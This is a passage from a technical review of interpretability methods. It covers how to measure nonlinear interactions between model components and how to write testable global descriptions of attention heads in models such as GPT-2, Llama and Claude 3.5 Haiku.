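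The shortcut fails when the pattern is absent. In a pure XOR, neither input has an effect on average, so splitting on either one first doesn't improve a tree's predictions. Butler and colleagues confirmed in simulations that their trees did poorly on functions with a few high-order interactions and no lower-order ones.

*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) presents a faster way to calculate interaction indices exactly from a set of trees. Its method, ProxySHAP, had lower error than ProxySPEX across 54 datasets and also works with more than 1,000 inputs. The trees can predict the network's output wrongly, so ProxySHAP has an optional correction based on the remaining prediction errors. The correction is noisy, so Thies and colleagues recommend it for interactions of up to $k$ inputs only if the number of inputs $n$ is below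 30 or the number of model runs is far above $n^{k-1}$.

These methods make interaction indices practical at a useful scale, but they were developed mainly to explain one prediction at a time from the input's words, image patches or table columns. Their results are local to that input, and 1,000 sources is still far fewer than the millions of features in a large transcoder.

### Dividing the variance

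A variance decomposition starts from a distribution of inputs instead of a single baseline. The method, also called functional ANOVA (analysis of variance), writes the output as a mean plus terms for single sources, pairs and larger groups:

$$f(x) = f_0 + \sum_i f_i(x_i) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j) + \dots$$

The terms are averages of $f$ with some sources held fixed:

$$f_0 = \mathbb{E}[f], \qquad f_i = \mathbb{E}[f \mid x_i] - f_0, \qquad f_{ij} = \mathbb{E}[f \mid x_i, x_j] - f_i - f_j - f_0$$

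MacLeod and colleagues propose a decomposition of this kind for interpretability, with the distribution left to the researcher. If the sources vary independently, the terms are uncorrelated and their variances add up to the variance of $f$. The Sobol index of a pair is its share of that total:

$$S_{ij} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(f_{ij})}{\mathrm{Var}(f)}$$

Larger groups have their own indices. If each of the three sources in the last example is on half the time, independently of the others, the shares are:

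| Term | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Each source alone | 26.8% |
| Each pair | 0.08% |
| All three together | 19.5% |

The pair index for $A$ and $B$ is almost zero for the same reason that their Shapley interaction is. In the decomposition, their interaction appears in the three-way term, so a researcher who computes only pair indices would miss it. That term shows that the way $A$ and $B$ combine depends on $C$.

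A standard sampling scheme estimates all the single-source and pair indices with $m(2n+2)$ model runs, where $m$ is the number of random samples. For 96 heads and 1,000 samples, that is 194,000 runs. The three-way terms are harder to estimate, since 96 heads form almost 143,000 triples.

Butler and colleagues come close to such a decomposition for attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B. They took three layers (96 heads) at a time, switched off 5,000 random sets of heads, and measured the model's accuracy on 120 history questions for each set. At 1.7 seconds per set, this took about 2.5 hours on one H100 GPU. The squared coefficients in their method are variance components when each head is on or off with equal probability. They found that interactions, especially those within a layer, accounted for a much larger share of the variance in the deeper layers.

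They then used the fitted interactions to choose which heads to remove. The pruned models answered more held-out questions correctly than models pruned using only single-head effects, so the interactions were real enough to be useful. Part of the within-layer share could come from the experiment itself, because switching off heads also scaled up the remaining heads in the same layer. The scaling can't easily explain the increase with depth, since they applied it the same way in every layer.

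Accuracy over 120 questions is also an average. If two heads were redundant on half the questions and worked only in combination on the rest, these opposite interactions could cancel in the average before the decomposition began. To detect this, a researcher would have to decompose the output separately for each prompt or include properties of the prompt among the sources.

### What a global measure needs

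These examples suggest several requirements for a measure of nonlinear interaction that holds across inputs:

- It needs a stated input distribution, because the same pair can have an interaction of $-0.84$ in one context and $+0.74$ in another.
- The changes must be as large as those that occur on real text, since tiny changes miss what happens on the other side of a saturated softmax.
- Sources must change together as well as separately, or redundant ones will look unimportant.
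- The scores of competing keys must be able to vary, with the softmax recomputed each time.
- The summary has to preserve how the interaction depends on context.
- The number of pairs must be small enough to measure.

| Requirement | Hessian | Integrated Hessians | Shapley interactions | Variance decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input distribution | No, one input | No, a baseline | No, a baseline | Yes |
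| Realistic size | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the distribution is realistic |
| Joint changes | Only tiny ones | Along one path | All subsets | All combinations |
| Competing keys | At current scores | If the path changes them | If they are among the sources | If the distribution varies them |
| Context preserved | No | One prompt at a time | No, for a pair index | In higher-order terms |
| Tractable pairs | Limited by memory | Hundreds of inputs | About 10 exactly, 1,000 by sampling | About 100 heads so far |

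Variance decomposition meets the most requirements but takes a lot of compute. None of the methods can handle every pair of features in a large transcoder. TWERA can narrow the list of pairs with little compute, but it would miss features that reliably suppress their targets.

It also matters whether the measurement is meant to find components that suffice to recover a behaviour or components whose removal disables it. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) points out that these can differ, because backups elsewhere may preserve the behaviour. Removal can also disable a behaviour by damaging components that other tasks also use, so a large joint effect does not prove that a set of heads is specific to one task.

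### Correlated features

A serious objection to changing sources independently is that features do not vary independently on real text. For example, a feature for Polish surnames will rarely be active without one for surnames in general. But computing $I_{AB}$ requires the output with each feature on alone, and an experiment that forces the model into that state may measure behaviour that no text produces. Switching off a random half of the heads in three layers has the same problem.

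Suppose $A$ and $B$ in the two-key head are always on together or off together. If the gap starts at $-2$, it is then always either $-2$ or 10. The interaction of $-0.84$ depends on the weight of 0.982 at a gap of 4, but that gap never occurs. Another head could have a different weight at a gap of 4 and behave identically on every text, but its interaction would be different.

Using the real joint distribution doesn't fully solve this. When sources are correlated, the variances of the terms no longer have to add up to the total, and part of the variance could belong to either source. MacLeod and colleagues define an average interaction that does take account of correlation:

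$$K_f(A,B) = \mathbb{E}_{(A,B)}[f] - \mathbb{E}_A \mathbb{E}_B[f]$$

The first mean uses the joint distribution, and the second draws each source independently. For sources that are either on or off, $K_f$ equals $I_{AB}$ times their covariance. If $A$ and $B$ are both on half the time and both off otherwise, $K_f$ is $-0.21$. If they are independent, $K_f$ is zero for any function, even XOR. $K_f$ therefore measures how much the correlation between the sources changes the average output, not how the sources combine inside the model.

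If two features always occur together in a text, a researcher can treat them as a single source without losing anything on that text. But the combined source can't be used to predict what happens on a prompt where only one of them is active.

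## Describing an attention head across all its inputs, and testing the description

An attribution for one prompt explains what a head did on that prompt. A general description of the head should also predict where it will attend on text not used to write the description. Researchers have tried to write such descriptions as matched pairs of features, symbolic rules, small subspaces and functions of position. How well these descriptions perform depends heavily on which new inputs the test includes.

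### Matched pairs of query and key features

The exact expansion of an attention score has a term for every active query feature paired with every active key feature. If 50 features are active at each of the two positions, there are 2,500 terms. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Progress on Attention*, tried to shorten this list with QK diagonalisation. The method passes a head's query and key vectors through two separate encoders and lets each query feature interact with only one key feature. In the simplest version, the reconstructed score is

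$$\hat{s}_{ij} = \sum_m f_m(q_i)\, g_m(k_j)$$

where $f_m$ and $g_m$ are the activations of the $m$-th query feature and its partner on the key side. A softmax turns these scores into an attention pattern. Training reduces the squared difference from the head's real pattern while keeping most features at zero.

This is an explanation only if the number of active pairs is much smaller than the head's dimension $d_h$. A dot product is already a sum of $d_h$ products, one for each coordinate, so a reconstruction with that many terms is no simpler.

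Jermyn and colleagues struggled to reach a normalised squared error of about 0.25 (zero would be a perfect match) with so few active features. In almost every variation they tried, roughly 1,000 induction features accounted for nearly all of the net effect on scores, and adding more features didn't reduce the error. When they trained on one head at a time, most of the other features never activated. When they trained on a whole layer, half of the other features raised scores and half lowered them, and the effects cancelled.

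The induction features were often interpretable, and some did something more abstract than repeat a token. One handled induction on surnames, and another on syllables that start with C or K. Jermyn and colleagues suspect that no reasonable number of such pairs can reproduce real attention patterns, though they can't rule out a problem with their training setup. They ask readers to treat the work like a colleague's preliminary results at a lab meeting.

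Each pair in this version has rank 1, so it compares the query and the key along a single direction. That may be why induction took so many features. A head that matches any token with its earlier copy would need a separate rank-1 pair for each kind of token, whereas one higher-rank feature could cover every kind. Jermyn and colleagues therefore turned to high-rank features, whose query-side and key-side activations are vectors that interact through a dot product.

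### Rules for when an output feature activates

Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) wrote their descriptions as explicit rules in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of every head in GPT-2 small and tried to predict when each output feature activates. Their rules use two numbers that depend only on weights. One is the strength of a query feature paired with a key feature in the QK circuit. The other is the value score of a key feature, which measures how much the key feature promotes the output feature when the head copies it.

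The rules come in three types:

- A skip-gram rule promotes an output when one feature appears anywhere before another. For example, a Canadian city followed later by "speaks" promotes "English".
- An absence rule blocks the output when a particular key is present. "Montreal" followed by "speaks" should not promote "English".
- A counting rule depends on how often something occurs. One first-layer feature tends to be more active when the word "games" has appeared several times.

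With 24,576 input features, there are about 604 million possible pairs of query and key features for each output feature. Friedman and colleagues kept the 100 key features with the highest value scores and, for each one, the 100 query features most strongly connected to it. They ranked these 10,000 pairs either by the product of the value score and the connection strength or by an average gradient over a small set of training examples.

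The skip-gram rules were tested by using them to predict whether an output feature would be active on held-out text. A rule predicts "active" if its query feature is active at the current token, its key feature is active at that token or an earlier one, and both numbers are positive. Around 100 rules were enough to describe most features well. Predictions were generally worse in higher layers, where features also needed more rules.

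This does test prediction, but the test is easy. The positive examples were the texts that activated a feature most strongly, and the negative examples were random texts on which it was inactive. Few random texts come close to matching a rule, so the test hardly penalises a rule that predicts activity too often, a limitation that Friedman and colleagues acknowledge.

The skip-gram rules also ignore competition between keys. Under such a rule, the two-key head would copy "Mary" whenever that name has appeared and a name is expected at the query position, even on prompts where "John" receives nearly all the attention.

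Absence rules describe part of this competition. One first-layer feature activates at the end of web addresses, when "://" comes before "com". The token "twitter" has a stronger connection to "com" than "://" does (0.097 versus 0.079), but its value score is slightly negative ($-0.007$). When "twitter" is in the text, it draws attention away from "://" and the feature stays off. In a test on first-layer features, Friedman and colleagues inserted one to four copies of such distracting tokens at the start of a text, and average activation fell further with each copy.

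It is hard to tell how common absence rules are. The paper's figures range from over a quarter of features to a majority, and its search for distractors was lenient. A feature counted as a distractor if its connection to the query was stronger than the original key's and its value score was negative, however slightly. Among 24,576 candidates, some would probably qualify through interference alone. On real text, a distractor was present in 5–25% of the examples that matched a skip-gram rule, which is often enough to make a description inaccurate if it leaves distractors out.

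### Subspaces found by comparing matches with mismatches

*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* starts from a guess about what a head matches on. The researchers collect queries together with keys that match them on one property, such as belonging to the category the prompt asks for, and keys that don't. They then compute

$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}[q k^{\top} \mid \text{match}] - \mathbb{E}[q k^{\top} \mid \text{mismatch}]$$

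The subtraction cancels anything else about the keys that is the same on average in both groups. A singular value decomposition of $\Delta C$ gives paired directions for queries and keys, and the number of large singular values estimates how many dimensions the property occupies.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers studied heads that pick out the items of a requested category from a list. Each of five categories, such as fruits and vehicles, took up a single dimension. To test these directions, they swapped the corresponding coordinates between the keys of an item in the requested category and an item outside it. Attention shifted towards the wrong item much more than when they swapped five random dimensions. Some attention stayed on the correct item, so these heads must also use something besides these directions.

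They also studied prompts that describe nine objects in lettered boxes and end with a question, such as which box contains the jam. Some heads find the box using two subspaces, one with two or three dimensions for the object's place in the list and one with nine or ten for the object's identity. Changing the keys in either subspace moved some of the attention to another box, and changing them in both moved most of it.

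The researchers built the subspace for list order from prompts that always asked about the same object, and it passed a test on prompts that asked about other objects. This is good evidence that the subspace represents order rather than one object's name. But the test prompts still listed objects in boxes, so the result doesn't show what the same heads do in ordinary prose.

The method also requires a person to name the property in advance. It can confirm that a head uses a property and estimate how many dimensions that property occupies, but it can't list everything else the head does. Order and identity explained only part of the scores for the box prompts. In the toy models, the estimated ranks were wrong when the head had too few dimensions to keep two properties apart.

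### Heads with a stable softmax denominator

The softmax is an obstacle for any general description because its denominator contains every key in the context. *Positional kernels of attention heads*, a post from March 2025, deals with heads whose denominator hardly changes from text to text. The analysis works best in the first layer of GPT-2 small, where a key is approximately the sum of a part for its position and a part for its token. The exponential turns this sum into a product, so for a fixed query, the weight on position $j$ is

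$$a_j = \frac{\pi_j\, c_j}{\sum_m \pi_m\, c_m}$$

Here $c_j$ depends on the token at position $j$, and the positional kernel $\pi_j$ depends on the position. The kernel is the attention pattern the head would have if every position held the same token. If the denominator is nearly constant, each token's weight depends only on that token and its position, so a researcher can describe the head one token at a time.

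*Contextual attention heads in the first layer of GPT-2* explains when this should hold. If the tokens were independent draws from one distribution, the variance of the denominator would be

$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\sum_m \pi_m c_m\Big) = \Big(\sum_m \pi_m^2\Big)\, \mathrm{Var}(c)$$

For a kernel spread evenly over $m$ tokens, the first factor is $1/m$. If the content factor $c$ has a standard deviation equal to its mean, the denominator typically varies by about 14% when the kernel covers 50 tokens and by 45% when it covers five. A saturated head is the extreme case, because a single key supplies nearly the whole denominator. Treating the denominator as constant there would leave out which key the head attends to, which is what the description is meant to explain.

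Six of the twelve heads in the first layer fit these conditions. Their kernels are similar and decay over about 50 tokens, so together the heads compute roughly a weighted average of recent tokens. After measuring the denominators on one sample text, the researcher could use the weights to find neurons that respond to this average. About 100 of the 3,072 neurons in the first MLP layer passed the chosen threshold, and most responded to a topic, a language or a sentiment.

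One of these neurons distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. British spellings raise its activation and American spellings lower it. The texts that activate it most strongly are mainly price lists full of pound signs, so an automated tool had labelled it a feature for regions and financial amounts. The description based on weights is better here because it covers the tokens that lower the activation as well as those that raise it.

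The predictions were moderately accurate on real text. For a neuron that activates on religious writing, they matched the overall shape of the activations and were mostly right about whether the neuron would be active, but individual values were off by about 0.5. On prose with a typical density of keywords, the author expects an error of at most 25% for the worst of the six heads.

According to *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025), the method needs a head with a broad kernel and weak dependence on content, and text with a fixed distribution of tokens. Denominators measured on prose may therefore be wrong for code. The split between position and content is only a heuristic in later layers, where keys also contain information such as the number of the current sentence.

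### A head with three behaviours

In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) studied what individual heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku do across a broad range of text. They used an interactive Anthropic tool, also called HeadVis, that shows a head's attention on many examples, along with QK attributions and plots of its queries, keys and outputs.

Work on how the model tracks line length had already identified an early head that attends from one newline to the previous one and helps compute the line's width. On ordinary text, the head also does two unrelated things. When the tokenizer splits a long word, such as "interpretability" into "interpret" and "ability", the head often attends from the later part to the earlier one. It does the same with years from 1000 to 1999, which the tokenizer splits after the "1", so in "1776" the head attends from "776" to "1".

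These three behaviours accounted for most of the examples the researchers examined. The queries, keys and outputs for the three also formed separate clusters in a principal component analysis, which plots data along its directions of greatest variation. The researchers use such plots to suggest hypotheses, not to test them, because directions with high variance may not affect attention. But together with the token patterns, the plots made them fairly confident that a single head produced all three behaviours.

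Attributions on single examples paired a key feature for the token "1" with a query feature for the three-digit ending of a year, which suggested that the head attends strongly for all years from 1000 to 1999. The researchers then tested this by changing only the year in the prompt, and the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986.

The attributions were correct for the examples they described, but the rule for all thousand years was an extrapolation from a few of them. An attribution for 1776 measures the connection between the features for "1" and "776". The connection between "1" and "990" depends on different features and could have a different strength.

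The rule fails only for 1987 to 1999, which are 13 of the 1,000 years, so a random sample of years could easily have missed them. But those years are probably among the more common ones in modern text. A description can therefore do very well over a list of possible inputs and noticeably worse on the text a model usually processes.

### A head that attends to the odd one out

A head in the middle layers of the same model was harder to describe. Most of its attention was between places, people and teams, but it did not simply link each team to its own players. It attended to the basketball player Jason Kidd from "Knicks" but not from "Nets", although he is best known as a Nets player.

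Luger and colleagues suspected that the head avoids attending between items that belong together. They generated 185 sentences that each list five cities and state that all are in one country, although one is foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the country's token attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four. If attention did not depend on which country the cities were in, this would have happened about 20% of the time.

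The head's query and key vectors fit this result. After the average vectors for countries and for cities were subtracted, a country's query had a mean cosine similarity of $-0.47$ with the keys of its own cities and 0.01 with those of foreign cities. In the residual stream, the similarity between a country and its own cities was positive, at 0.17, so the head's weights reverse the sign of an association the model already represents.

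On ordinary text, the pattern was much less clear. Some of the head's examples had nothing to do with places, and in others it attended from one place to another in the same region, with no odd one out. Luger and colleagues think they have isolated only part of what the head does with places.

One example shows why a description in terms of tokens can fail. In a text about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh", with an attention weight of 0.87. An earlier head had attended from that "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and written features related to Zambia at the position of the "a". When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08.

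This supports the idea that the head suppresses attention between things that belong together. But the median weight for 51 other African countries was only 0.27. The rule correctly predicts that most of these countries attend to "a" more than Zambia does, but it doesn't explain why Ivory Coast attends so much more than the typical country.

### One task with several circuits

Descriptions of whole circuits have a similar problem. In February 2026, Franco and colleagues found that GPT-2 small's circuits for single prompts of the "Mary" task fell into clear groups according to the order of the names, while in Pythia-160M the groups depended on smaller changes in wording. Gemma-2 2B also used different circuits for different formats. They compared circuits across 15 variations in wording, using both the edges that two circuits shared and the directions in which components communicated.

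In both of GPT-2 small's groups, head 9 in layer 9 moves the correct name to the output, but it receives different information in each. When the correct name comes second, as in "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads mark "Kelly" with a signal that Franco and colleagues' automated labels describe as the second item in a parallel pair. When the correct name comes first, the signals mark more general features of the sentence's structure. The summed signals that reached the head's query in the two cases had a negative cosine similarity.

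A description of this head based on prompts in only one order could therefore fail on prompts in the other. If the order determines which signals the head uses, a researcher could write a description for each order and predict which one applies. For Pythia-160M, the descriptions would have to be divided by wording instead.

GPT-2 may not use separate mechanisms for the two orders, despite the clean split. A score is the product of a query-side signal and a key-side signal, so reversing the sign of both leaves it unchanged. A single mechanism that attends wherever the two signs agree could therefore receive opposite signals at the query in the two orders. The labels point to two mechanisms, but a language model wrote them, and Franco and colleagues call them suggestive rather than conclusive. Their method also doesn't trace what caused an MLP layer to produce a signal, so different signals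 might have a common cause earlier in the network.

### Cases with conditions, or better units

One reading of these results is that a global description has to be a set of cases, each with its own conditions. The head for line widths would get three entries, and the entry for years would end at 1986. The circuit for the "Mary" task would get one entry for each order of the names. Such a list matches what the researchers observed and is easy to test, but it could become very long and would omit any case that no one had thought to look for.

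The other reading is that heads are the wrong units. Neurons in MLP layers look just as irregular, and transcoders made those layers easier to understand by replacing neurons with features. Luger and colleagues hope to find similar units for attention, and suspect that the line-width head's three behaviours would then appear as three separate features.

Another head that Luger and colleagues studied suggests that one mechanism can produce behavior that looks varied. The head attends to the correct answer in multiple-choice questions, and in other texts it attends to different content that the model has marked as relevant. Different features are active each time. These features point in nearly unrelated directions in the residual stream, but the head's key weights map them close together, so the head treats them alike. The researchers' best guess is that this head does one thing, but they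 don't have a description precise enough to test on new examples, which is the test that the rule for years failed.

There is also some evidence that one behaviour can be spread over several heads. Jermyn and colleagues trained a transcoder whose features move information between tokens using a mixture of a layer's attention patterns. When they restricted each feature to one head, the transcoder usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error, and the features were harder to interpret. Still, Luger and colleagues know of no confirmed case in a real language model of a behaviour that can be understood only by looking at several heads together.

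Better units would probably remove some conditions but not others. Splitting the line-width head into three units would separate newlines from years, but the unit for years would still stop working at 1987. The units might also be hard to interpret. Luger and colleagues doubt that sums of rank-1 heads can approximate every real head well, which fits the trouble with QK diagonalisation. Some units may therefore need many dimensions, and researchers have little experience interpreting such objects.

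Some conditions in a head's description may arise because it describes attention weights instead of scores. Suppose a head gives key A a score of 10, key B a score of 5 and one other key a score of 0. With A present, B receives 0.7% of the attention, and without A it receives 99.3%. Someone who looks only at the weights would write "attend to B unless A is present", although the scores follow one fixed ranking. Luger and colleagues note that they studied only one query and one key at a time, so they would have missed any behaviour of this kind.

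An experiment on the "Mary" task could help decide between the two readings. A researcher could choose units and fit a description on prompts with one order of the names, then use it to predict attention on prompts with the other order. Accurate predictions would be strong evidence for a single mechanism, but failure would be less informative because a different choice of units might still succeed.
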